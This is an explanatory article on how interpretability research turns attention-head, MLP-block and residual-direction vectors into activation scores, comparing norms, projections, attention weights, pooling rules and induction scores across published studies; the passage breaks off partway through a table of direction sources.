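# How Interpretability Research Defines Activation for Attention Heads, Directions and MLP Blocks

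## Why a vector has no single activation value

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work internally. Researchers usually study one component at a time, where a component is any part of the network that they treat as a unit. To guess what a component does, they often run the model on a large body of text, give the component an activation score on each passage (a single number for how strongly it responded), and read the passages with the highest scores, called the component's top examples. If these are all contract clauses, a sensible first guess is that the component deals with legal language.

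Activation is simplest to define for a neuron, because a neuron outputs one number. Other components of a language model involve vectors, which are lists of numbers and have no natural order. For example, (3, −1, 2) is higher than (0, 4, 1) in its first entry but lower in its second. Researchers studying these components must therefore make several decisions to turn vectors into a score, and many papers don't discuss some of these decisions.

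### Neurons, heads, MLP blocks and directions

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers that each add something to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the model converts it into logits, one score for each possible next token.

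The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), one of a layer's two parts, works on each token position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. Each number the nonlinear function produces is the activation of one neuron, and there are typically four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the field, reports the convention that a neuron has fired when this number is positive. The survey traces much of the current work to Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL from the texts that activated it strongly. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1 when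 a second model used them to predict the neuron's activity. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of text, which makes any single description hard to write. But a neuron's activation is already a single number, so nobody had to decide how to define it. The output of the whole MLP block is instead a vector as long as the residual stream, the sum of the contributions of thousands of neurons.

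The attention layer moves information between tokens, and it consists of several heads that work in parallel. Write xⱼ for the residual stream at position j. At position i, a head computes its output in three steps:

1. It multiplies each xⱼ by a value matrix V, which gives a value vector vⱼ = V xⱼ.
2. It mixes the value vectors into a result vector rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ. Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, the share (between 0 and 1) of the head's attention that token i gives to token j.
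3. It multiplies the result by an output matrix O, which gives hᵢ = O rᵢ, and adds this to the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues divide a head into a QK circuit, which sets the attention weights, and an OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lists this division as one of three reasons why heads are harder to visualize than neurons. The other two are that a head can write in many different directions and that its activity is spread over the whole context.

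A direction in the residual stream is an arrow that a researcher picks out in the vector space, not a built-in part of the model. A researcher might choose one because, for example, texts with positive sentiment lie further along it than texts with negative sentiment. In *AxBench*, a benchmark of methods for finding such directions, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found one by taking the average vector from texts with a concept and subtracting the average vector from texts without it.

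Researchers have to choose how to reduce a vector to a single score because the residual stream has no "privileged basis", as Elhage and colleagues put it. Rotating the space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning, and a score such as the largest coordinate could change under such a rotation. Once a researcher specifies a direction, its dot product with the residual stream is an obvious candidate for the score. Attention heads and MLP blocks already have an output on every text, but the architecture provides no preferred direction along which to measure it.

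### Which vector to measure

For a head, the vector could be rᵢ, before the output matrix, or hᵢ, after it. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is unusual in discussing the choice. To find heads that do so little that one can switch them off, it measures rᵢ rather than hᵢ, because the output matrix mixes all the heads of a layer into one shared space, where two heads' contributions can cancel.

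We also have reason to prefer hᵢ, because the length of rᵢ depends partly on how training happened to distribute scale between V and O. If we multiplied every entry of V by ten and divided every entry of O by ten, the head would write exactly the same output and hᵢ would stay the same, but rᵢ would be ten times longer.

In practice, the choice between rᵢ and hᵢ made a modest difference. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested both on three models and counted how many heads they could switch off while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stayed within 1% of the original. The average was 8.6% of heads with rᵢ and 8.3% with hᵢ. The differences were larger in individual models. Using hᵢ instead of rᵢ raised the share from 7.5% to 9.0% in Qwen2.5-7B and lowered it from 11.0% to 9.9% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The experiment tested which heads are dispensable, so it does not settle whether the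 two vectors would give the same top examples for one head.

A second choice is whether to measure a head's whole output at a position or the contribution of a single token pair. The output hᵢ is the sum of the contributions aᵢⱼ O V xⱼ from all the tokens j that position i attends to. Luger and colleagues use the pair version when they sort a head's activity into types of behavior, because it shows which token the information came from. The two versions can give quite different lengths. If position i attends to two tokens that contribute (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each contribution has length 3, but the output has length 0.

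### From a vector to a number

Let h be the chosen vector, u a direction of length 1, and y an output of interest, such as the logit of the correct next token. Five ways of getting a number recur in the literature:

- **Norm**, the length of the vector whatever its direction: ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + …).
- **Projection**, the extent of the vector along the chosen direction: u·h = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + ….
- **Cosine similarity**, the projection divided by the norm, so that only direction counts: (u·h) / ‖h‖.
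- **Gradient attribution**, an estimate of the vector's contribution to the output: g·h, where the gradient g gives the rate at which y changes with each entry of h.
- **Ablation**, the measured change when one replaces the vector with something else: y(h) − y(h₀), where h₀ is zero, an average, or the vector from another input.

Attribution is a linear approximation to ablation with h₀ = 0, and the two would be equal if y were linear in h.

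To see how much the scores can differ, suppose a head writes a two-dimensional vector and a researcher has recorded it on four texts, A to D. The chosen direction is (0, 1), and the third column gives the gradient of the target logit on each text.

| Text | Head's output | Gradient | Norm | Projection | Cosine | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 0) | (0, 1) | **6** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
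| B | (3, 3) | (0, 0.1) | 4.24 | **3** | 0.71 | 0.3 |
| C | (0, −4) | (0, −1) | 4 | −4 | −1 | **4** |
| D | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | **1** | 2 |

Each score ranks a different text first. The head's output vector is longest on A, but it has no component along the chosen direction and doesn't affect the target logit. B's output has the largest component along the direction, and an equally large component outside it. D's output is short but points exactly along the direction, so it ranks first by cosine. C's output points directly away from the direction, so it ranks last by both projection and cosine. But on C the target logit rises as the second coordinate falls, so the head raises the logit more there than on any other text.

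The ranking also depends on how signs are treated. Ranking by the absolute value of the projection would put C first instead of B, and ranking by the absolute value of the cosine would make C and D tie. Some methods in Wu and colleagues' benchmark set negative scores to zero, which would give C and A the same score. Some methods of finding a direction also give it an arbitrary sign. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) used such a method in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* and flipped a direction whenever its projections correlated negatively with the human labels.

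All four rankings are valid. A is useful for finding when the head writes a lot, and C for finding when it helps the model predict the right token. Confusion arises when a paper reports "top-activating examples" without making clear which ranking it used.

Papers therefore use different measures. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* defines a concept's activation on a token as the projection of the token's vector onto a unit direction. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) scores each attention head by the cosine similarity between its output and a concept vector, averaged over texts that contain the concept.

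Both scores require a direction, and *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) explicitly assumes that the model represents a concept as a single direction.

Researchers can also summarize a head using only its attention weights, without its output vector. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) uses the largest attention weight that the head gives to any token and lists three alternatives: the entropy of the weights (how evenly they spread), the weight on one particular token, and the norm of the head's output. Xu describes the norm as closer to the head's function but more laborious to extract. A head can have a large maximum weight but a small output norm if it puts nearly all its attention on an attention sink (a token, often the first, that receives much attention although it carries little meaning) and copies almost nothing from it. HeadVis, a tool by Luger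 and colleagues, sorts example texts by maximum attention weight but picks token pairs for closer analysis by output norm.

### Combining token positions

Each of these scores applies to a single token position or pair of positions. A text contains many of these, so ranking texts also requires a rule for turning the scores into one value per text, even for neurons. The table below shows the projection at each token of four invented texts, and the value that each of four common rules gives for each text.

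| Projections, token by token | Maximum | Mean | Sum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 6, 0, 0 | **6** | 1.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 3, 2 | 3 | **2.5** | 5 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | **8** | 1 |
| 0, 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | **4** |

Taking the maximum over tokens favors texts with one strong response, while summing favors long texts. The last token's value is a reasonable choice if the model has combined the meaning of the text by that point, which depends on the text and the concept.

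The result can also depend on whether one combines token positions before or after turning vectors into numbers. The order makes no difference when averaging projections, because the mean of the projections equals the projection of the mean vector. It does matter when averaging norms, since (3, 0) and (−3, 0) have an average length of 3, but their average vector has length 0. The maximum is the most likely to mislead. Wu and colleagues compute a score at every token and keep the highest. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) instead combines the vectors first, by mean, maximum, last token or a softmax-weighted sum, and then applies a learned direction. A maximum over vectors is taken separately for each coordinate, so the result can be a vector that occurred at no token in the text. It also depends on the coordinate system, which is arbitrary in the residual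 stream.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that taking the maximum over all tokens works poorly for raw activations, and showed how much such a rule can affect a comparison between methods. The study tested probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Some probes used the raw activations, and others used the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained network that rewrites an activation vector as a few active features from a large dictionary. When both kinds used only the last token, the SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes took the maximum over all tokens and the raw-activation probes still used only the last one, the SAE probes won on 19.6%. That figure fell to 8.7% when the raw-activation probes could also combine tokens.

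*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that researchers rarely treat pooling across a text's tokens as an experimental choice. It compares 19 pooling methods on 17 concepts and three older open models, using AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it (0.5 is chance). The best method, a hierarchical scheme of windows, averaged 0.780, and the last token averaged 0.764. The gap is small because many concepts were either very easy or nearly impossible for every method. On six concepts of medium difficulty, it ranged from 0.042 to 0.113. How the direction was constructed made a larger difference, about 0.15.

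Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found more support for using the last token in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. When they kept the direction fixed and changed only the rule for scoring a text, taking the maximum over tokens gave an AUROC 0.04 to 0.10 lower than reading the last token in all six combinations of three models and two concepts. However, they had fitted the direction at the last token, so the result shows that such a direction works less well at other positions, not that the maximum is a poor rule in general. When they averaged the vectors and fitted the direction again, the mean did slightly worse than the last token for truthfulness and about equally well for the sentiment of reviews.

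The two studies may have reached different results because they used different kinds of text. Most of Agarwal's passages are windows of 300 to 500 tokens that end at arbitrary points. A truthfulness example in Sadeghi and Becker is a question with a short answer, and its last token completes the claim. Hazenoot and colleagues, who worked with single sentences from company reports and news, also found that no one rule was best for every concept. Their best probe for environmental content read the last token, while their best probes for social and governance content used the maximum. All of this evidence comes from concepts with known labels. A component whose role is unknown has no such labels, and the choice of rule affects what researchers hypothesize about it. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), for instance, collects the 150 sequences with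 the highest activations for each feature and studies the position of the maximum, which leaves out moderate activations.

### What to subtract or divide by

The scale of raw scores differs between layers and between models. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that in Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1.0 may be the largest of any head in the first layer but the smallest in the last. The scale varies even more between models. Sadeghi and Becker measured the average variance per dimension, within a class of texts, at about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. A deviation of 5 in a typical dimension would be about fifty standard deviations in the Llama model and less than a tenth of a standard deviation in the Gemma model.

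Papers correct for this in several ways. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues divide a head's average norm by the mean of the average norms of all heads in its layer, so a score of 0.1 means a tenth of the layer's mean. Xu records only whether a head's score on a text is above that head's median score. Wu and colleagues rescale each concept's scores to run from 0 to 1 over the dataset.

Only some of these operations can change a component's top examples. Dividing all of a component's scores by the same positive constant, or rescaling them to run from 0 to 1, keeps its texts in the same order and matters only for comparisons between components. Dividing by a quantity that varies from text to text can change the order. Cosine similarity does this by dividing each projection by the length of that text's vector, as does dividing by a layer average computed separately for each input.

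Subtracting the average is most useful when a component writes much the same thing on every text. Luger and colleagues used it to study a head that attends from the name of a country to cities in other countries. A head's attention weights depend on how well the query vector of the attending token matches the key vector of each token it can attend to. They subtracted the average country query from each country's query and the average city key from each city's key, which left the part specific to each place. After subtraction, the average cosine similarity between queries and keys was −0.47 for a country and its own cities, and 0.01 for a country and foreign cities.

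Subtracting the head's average output can also change which text ranks highest. In the example of texts A to D, the average is (2.25, 0.25). After it is subtracted from all four vectors, C has the largest norm (4.81), followed by A (3.76), and B replaces D as the text with the highest cosine (0.96 against 0.61). Projection falls by 0.25 on every text, so B still has the highest. C still has the highest attribution, at 4.25. Attribution now estimates the effect of replacing the head's output with its average instead of with zero.

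## Attention weights and output norms

The attention weight between two tokens always lies between 0 and 1, so a researcher can score an attention head from its weights and ignore its output vector. The main alternative is the norm of that vector, which measures how much the head writes rather than where it attends.

### The case for attention weights

In any head, layer or model, an attention weight of 0.9 means that nine tenths of the head's attention from one token goes to another, whereas an output norm of 0.9 may be large in one layer and tiny in the next. Each weight also belongs to a specific pair of tokens, so a researcher can draw it as a line between two words and check whether the pairing makes sense.

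A drawback of the fixed scale is that the weights from any one position must add up to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. Attention spread evenly over ten tokens gives each a weight of 0.1, and over a thousand tokens 0.001, so a weight of 0.3 is more remarkable in a long text. In a model where tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, the first token always attends to itself with a weight of exactly 1. Anyone who ranks texts by maximum weight has to leave that position out, or every text will have a maximum of 1.

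### The induction score

Attention weights are most useful when researchers know in advance which tokens a head should attend to. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. If "Ellery" followed "Mrs" once, then at the next "Mrs" the head attends to "Ellery" and makes it a more likely next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines such a head by two behaviors on repeated random tokens. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared, and in copying, the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

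The prefix-matching score, also called the induction score, uses only attention weights. Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common, and repeat the sequence four times. They then average the weights that the head gives to the tokens that came right after earlier copies of the current token. Using random tokens rules out other explanations, since only the earlier repeats make the next token predictable. Since a correction in September 2022, the paper's definition has reversed the order by describing the attended tokens as "followed by" the current token.

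Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give an unambiguous formula. Suppose that a sequence of N tokens appears twice, and write a(i, j) for the weight that position i gives to position j. Then

I = [a(N+1, 2) + a(N+2, 3) + … + a(2N−1, N)] / (N−1).

On the sequence A B C D A B C D, the score is the average of three attention weights: from the second A to the first B, from the second B to the first C, and from the second C to the first D. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the head scores 0.7. A head that puts all its attention on the matching token each time scores 1. The score measures the head as a whole, so it doesn't rank texts, but the same weights can be used as an activation score on any text that contains a repetition.

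The score is easy to apply in new settings. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) applied it to SpiritLM, a model that processes both speech and text tokens, and found similar distributions of high-scoring heads for speech, text and a mixture of the two.

The values are less clearly comparable between studies. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that only about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, with some as high as 0.98. Bajaj and colleagues report an average score of 0.34 for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. The first study's prompts repeated 50 random tokens four times and the second's repeated 1,000 common tokens twice, but that difference alone seems unlikely to explain such a gap. A threshold like 0.3 from one study should not be used in another.

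High-scoring heads matter for repetition. Bajaj and colleagues showed models 500 words in random order, repeated the word at index 250, and measured the probability that the models gave to the word that had followed it the first time. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this probability was 0.42% after they removed the single highest-scoring head and 0.02% after they removed the top 100. Removing random heads raised the probability in every model except the base version of Gemma. But the average score was a poor guide to how strongly a model repeats. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a higher average than the Qwen model (0.31 against 0.26), yet it gave the next word a probability of only about 0.07%, whether one head or 100 were removed.

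Other work shows that the score can miss much of the behavior. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) replaced the outputs of each model's five highest-scoring heads with their averages. This removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain that the model got from seeing a block of tokens a second time. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) trained models with a penalty on prefix matching. Two of the penalty settings lowered the scores, but the models still learned to repeat random sequences. In one example, the model used information from positions next to the expected ones, which the score doesn't count.

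The score also does not measure what the head does with the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues therefore measure copying separately. They convert the head's output into changes in the logits, subtract the average change, set negative values to zero, and compute the attended token's share of the remaining increase. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) also reports a matching score and a copying score, both of which are 1 for an ideal induction head. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) calls the prefix-matching score "observational" and also measures how much the correct token's logit drops when the head's output is set to zero.

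### Weight times norm

The argument for looking beyond weights follows from rearranging the formula for a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, start from the usual formula for the output at position i. With a bias b (a constant that some models add to every value vector), it is

hᵢ = O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (V xⱼ + b).

Matrix multiplication distributes over sums, so the output matrix O can move inside:

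hᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(xⱼ) = O (V xⱼ + b).

The output is thus a sum with one vector per token. Token j contributes aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), and because a weight is never negative, the length of this contribution is

‖aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = aᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖.

The size of a token's contribution to a head's output depends on both its attention weight and the length of its transformed vector. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a comma whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a noun whose transformed vector has length 5. The comma contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the noun one of length 0.5. By weight, the head attends mostly to the comma, but the noun's contribution is more than five times as large.

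This matters because transformed vectors vary in length. Kobayashi and colleagues measured their lengths, ‖f(x)‖, in BERT-base, an early language model that fills in masked words, using 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. Within a head, the standard deviation of the length averaged 22% of the mean. In the most variable head, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

### What changed in BERT and in translation

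Earlier research had found that many heads in BERT give very large weights to commas, periods and the separator token [SEP], which marks the end of a paragraph. Yet changing the weights on [SEP] barely affected the model's predictions. One hypothesis was that heads attend to [SEP] when they have nothing useful to add.

The norms fit that hypothesis. When Kobayashi and colleagues plotted weight times norm instead of weight alone, the contributions of [SEP] and punctuation became small. Weight and norm tended to offset each other. The rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for the opening token [CLS], −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Ranking by weight would therefore fill a head's top examples with separators in cases where the head was writing little.

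Rarer words also had longer transformed vectors, a pattern that did not appear in the attention weights. The rank correlation with a word's frequency rank was 0.75 for the norm but only 0.06 for the weight. Excluding special tokens and punctuation narrowed the difference, to 0.69 and 0.28.

Models newer than BERT, which dates from 2018, behave similarly. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe attention sinks whose value vectors have a norm near zero, and note that a head can also spread its attention over several such tokens. The head would then look active from its weights even though its output stayed close to zero.

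Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the norm against human annotations of which German word corresponds to each English word. They trained a German-to-English translation model and, for each English word, picked the German word with the largest attention weight, or the largest weight times norm. The table gives error rates, averaged over five training runs. The "input" columns match German words to the English word the model has just read, and the "output" columns match them to the one it is about to produce.

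| Layer used | Weight, input | Norm, input | Weight, output | Norm, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all layers | 68.5 | 60.4 | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Layer with the largest average norm | – | 25.0 | – | 83.0 |

The norm did better than the attention weight in every direct comparison. For input words, the norm at its best layer also had a lower error rate than the dedicated word-alignment program fast_align (28.4), but a higher one than GIZA++, another such program (21.0).

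In the bottom row, the layer with the largest norms gave the best alignment with input words but a very poor one with output words. Kobayashi and colleagues left this contrast unexplained, but it probably arose because the same early layer had the largest norms in both cases. That layer processes the word just read, so it aligns poorly with the next one. Its large norms correctly showed that it was writing a lot, but not which of the two words its output concerned.

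### Residual connections, normalization and feed-forward blocks

At each position, the model adds the attention output to the residual stream, so even a long output vector may make little difference if the residual stream vector is much longer. BERT then normalizes the sum by subtracting the mean of its entries, dividing by their standard deviation, multiplying each entry by a learned scale, and adding a learned constant.

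Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the method to these steps. If the vector y entering the normalization is a sum of pieces yⱼ, each piece becomes

γ ⊙ (yⱼ − m(yⱼ)) / s(y).

Here m(yⱼ) is the mean of the piece's entries, s(y) is the standard deviation of the whole vector's entries, γ is the learned scale, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The pieces add up exactly to the normalized vector, apart from the learned constant. However, changing one piece changes s(y) and so rescales all the others.

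The 2021 paper used this to ask how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens. It compared the length of the part from other tokens, c, with the length of the part from the token itself, s, using the ratio ‖c‖ / (‖c‖ + ‖s‖). The answer depended heavily on how much of the layer the calculation included:

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
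| Weight times norm | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| The same, plus the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Measured by attention weights alone, nearly all of a token's new representation comes from other tokens, but less than a fifth does when the measurement covers the whole attention block. An earlier method put the share at about 48% because it assumed that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. Kobayashi and colleagues found that they don't, because the attention output has a much smaller norm than the vector that bypasses it. This may be why researchers had been able to overwrite many heads' attention patterns with little loss of performance.

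The feed-forward block (another name for the MLP block) was harder to include because its nonlinear function does not distribute over sums. Suppose a neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, and one token contributes 3 to that input while another contributes −2. The neuron outputs 1, but applying the function to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, solved this with integrated gradients, a method that scales all inputs up together from zero and adds up each one's effect along the way. For a single neuron with function g, where g(0) = 0, and total input t, this gives a contribution z the share z · g(t)/t. In the example, the shares are 3 and −2, which correctly add up to 1. Repeating this for every neuron and multiplying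 the shares by the block's second matrix gives one vector per token, whose norm the researchers can take.

The experiments covered BERT, RoBERTa and two small left-to-right models, GPT-2 and OPT. The feed-forward blocks changed which tokens contributed most to a position, for example by strengthening the link between two pieces of the same word, but later steps undid much of the change. In most layers of BERT and GPT-2, the vector that bypassed the block was more than twice as long as the block's output. Normalization then shrank a few coordinates in which the block's output was unusually large. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of coordinates with the lowest scale γ, their measure of how much the block changed the pattern fell by more than half in BERT (0.21 to 0.09) and almost to zero in GPT-2 (0.15 to 0.02). A norm taken before normalization can therefore depend heavily on coordinates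 that the model then scales down. A later section discusses whether the model uses vector length at all.

### The longest head outputs in GPT-2

While these studies use norms to compare tokens, Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, used them to compare heads. They ran GPT-2 medium on 100 factual prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The capital of Norway is". They read vectors as words using the logit lens, which takes a vector from an earlier point in the model, converts it into logits the way the model converts its final vector, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. They then counted how many of their top 50 tokens two vectors shared.

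In each attention block, only the few heads with the largest output norms shared vocabulary with the block's total output. The same was true in GPT-2 XL, which is about four times larger. For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", the two heads with the largest output norms in one block had "Yamato" and "cities" as their top tokens. The logit lens gave "Tokyo" a probability below 1% before the block and 25% after it.

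This is good evidence that researchers can use norms to choose which heads to read first. It is weaker evidence that the model depends on those heads, because the block's output is the sum of the heads' outputs, and the longest vectors in a sum tend to determine its direction. Katz and Belinkov acknowledge that they ran no causal tests. They did find that in later layers the longest output also shared more vocabulary with the model's final prediction, which doesn't follow simply from adding the heads' outputs within one block.

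In the study, the heads' vectors also had almost no vocabulary in common with the block's output until they were multiplied by the output matrix, which is a reason to measure them after that step. Within each head, the value vectors with the highest attention weights shared the most vocabulary with the head's output. On these short prompts, attention weights were therefore a reasonable guide to which tokens mattered inside a head, while norms helped to choose among heads.

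### The norm of an MLP block

An MLP block has no attention weights, so the norm is the simplest score available for the block as a whole. Write nₖ for the activation of neuron k, wₖ for the vector that the neuron writes when its activation is 1, and b₂ for the block's output bias. The output at one position is

m = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + b₂,

and the score is ‖m‖.

The norm of an MLP block's output doesn't show which neurons produced it. If one group of neurons fires on legal language and another on French, and both write vectors of equal length, the two kinds of text get the same score. The block's top examples may then look like a random mixture even if each group has a clear role. Computing |nₖ| ‖wₖ‖ for each neuron shows which ones contribute most, but gives thousands of scores instead of one.

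Neurons that fire on almost every input may also make a block's output norm harder to interpret. Katz and Belinkov found that each of the last six layers of GPT-2 medium has at least one neuron that ranks among the layer's 100 most active, out of 4,096, more than 85% of the time. These neurons write vectors with exceptionally large norms, but the logit lens turns them into nearly even distributions over tokens. Katz and Belinkov suggest that the neurons may act as a constant added to the residual stream. If so, a high block norm could often mean that one of these neurons was slightly more active than usual.

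### Sign, cancellation and constant offsets

The vectors h and −h have the same norm, even though one may raise a token's logit and the other lower it. In GPT-2 small, some heads promote the name "Mary" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", while others suppress it. Norms alone would not reveal this difference, but Katz and Belinkov's diagrams do because they show the content of each vector.

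Contributions with opposite signs can also cancel. For two vectors p and q,

‖p + q‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖q‖² + 2 p·q.

When p and q point in opposing directions, the last term is negative and the sum can be shorter than either vector. A head can therefore have a large output norm even if the layer as a whole writes little, and a block with a small output norm may contain two large contributions that mostly cancel. The norms of the parts suit questions about the size of individual contributions, while the norm of the sum suits questions about how much reaches the residual stream.

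A constant offset distorts the ranking more subtly. Suppose that a component always writes the same vector c and adds a part d that depends on the text. If c is much longer than d, then

‖c + d‖ ≈ ‖c‖ + (c·d) / ‖c‖.

Since ‖c‖ is the same for every text, the norm now ranks texts by the projection of d onto c, a direction that nobody chose. With c = (10, 0), a text where d = (1, 0) gets a norm of 11, while a text where d = (0, 4) gets only 10.8, even though the component responded four times as strongly to the second text.

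Biases are one source of such offsets. Because the attention weights at a position add up to 1, a bias b in the value vectors adds the same vector Ob to the output wherever the head attends. The 2020 paper includes this vector in each token's contribution, while the 2023 paper by Kobayashi and colleagues separates it out, so the two definitions can give different norms for the same token.

### Repairs

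The usual remedy for an offset is to subtract the component's average output over many texts and take the norm of what remains, ‖h − h̄‖. If c is the average in the example above, the two texts now score 1 and 4. The new score is the distance the residual stream would move if one replaced the component's output with its average, as *The Communication Map of a Transformer* did with induction heads. Recent studies seem to use the average more often as a replacement than as a correction to a norm. Luger and colleagues did subtract averages, but from queries and keys rather than from a head's output.

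Subtracting the mean output can give a text a high score even when the head writes little or nothing on it. If a head writes about (10, 0) on nearly every text and nothing on one, that text has a centered norm of about 10 and may rank first. The centered norm measures how unusual the output is, so researchers should check whether the component wrote more or less than usual on the top examples.

To account for differences in scale between layers, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues divide a head's average norm by the layer average. In one OLMo-2 model, they looked for the threshold that would mark 15% of heads as possibly inactive on each of three benchmarks. The thresholds for this relative norm were nearly equal (0.457, 0.435 and 0.473), while those for the average attention weight on the first token varied more (0.077, 0.265 and 0.109), even though attention weights always lie between 0 and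 1. The relative norm also did well in the study's comparison of 12 ways to find inactive heads, which a later section discusses.

Dividing by the layer average lets one head with a very long output raise the average and make every other head in the layer look less active. It also doesn't account for sign or cancellation, because it still uses only lengths.

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), in *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, use a measure called ALTI that takes direction into account by asking how close each part z comes to the total r:

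proximity(z, r) = max(‖r‖₁ − ‖z − r‖₁, 0).

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by the sum of all proximities gives shares that add up to 1. Suppose three heads write (5, 0), (−3, 0) and (1, 1), for a total of (3, 1). Their proximities are 1, 0 and 2. The second head gets no share because its output points away from the total. The third gets the largest share, although its output is the shortest, because the first head's output overshoots the total. Proximity therefore takes direction into account, but an opposing head scores zero however strong its effect is.

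That matters in the model Bouger and colleagues studied, a classifier that detects attempts to hijack a language model with malicious instructions. Some heads pushed toward "attack" and others toward "benign", partly offsetting each other. The researchers therefore multiplied the shares by each head's projection onto the direction that separates the two answers. They then removed the six heads that ranked highest on each score and measured the fall in F1, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. For heads chosen from correctly detected attacks, F1 fell by 0.014 with the combined score, 0.009 with projection alone and 0.007 with shares alone. For heads chosen from correctly accepted prompts, the falls were 0.009, 0.015 and 0.009, in the same order. All the effects are small, but in both groups, removing the heads chosen by projection alone lowered F1 more than removing those chosen by shares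 alone.

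## Projection onto a chosen direction

A norm measures how much a component writes but not the content. To find out when a head writes something related to French, or when it switches on a particular neuron, a researcher can choose a unit vector u to represent that content and score the component by its projection, u·h. The component then counts as active when its output points toward u.

Projections add up, which norms do not. Because each component adds its output to the residual stream,

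u·(h₁ + h₂ + …) = u·h₁ + u·h₂ + ….

If two heads have projections of 3 and −1 and an MLP block has one of 0.5, together they move the residual stream by 2.5 along u. The sign shows whether a component writes toward the chosen content or away from it. The sum is correct only if h is the vector the component adds to the residual stream. Models in the OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 families normalize the attention output before adding it. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that skipping this step overstates the heads' contributions about threefold.

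A drawback of projection is interference. If a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, some of the features' directions must overlap. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, reading along one feature's direction also picks up features that overlap with it. Suppose u is (1, 0) and an unrelated feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A text on which the unrelated feature has a value of 5 gets a projection of 3 onto u, even if the feature u represents is absent. When features are rare, treating small projections as zero removes much of this interference.

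### Where directions come from

Researchers commonly take a direction from one of five places:

| Source | Direction | Meaning of a large projection |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of texts | Average vector on texts with a concept, minus the average on texts without it | The vector resembles the first set more than the second |
| Trained probe | Weights of a linear classifier | The classifier leans toward "concept present" |
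| SAE feature | Vector that the feature adds to the SAE's reconstruction | The component writes what the feature stands for |
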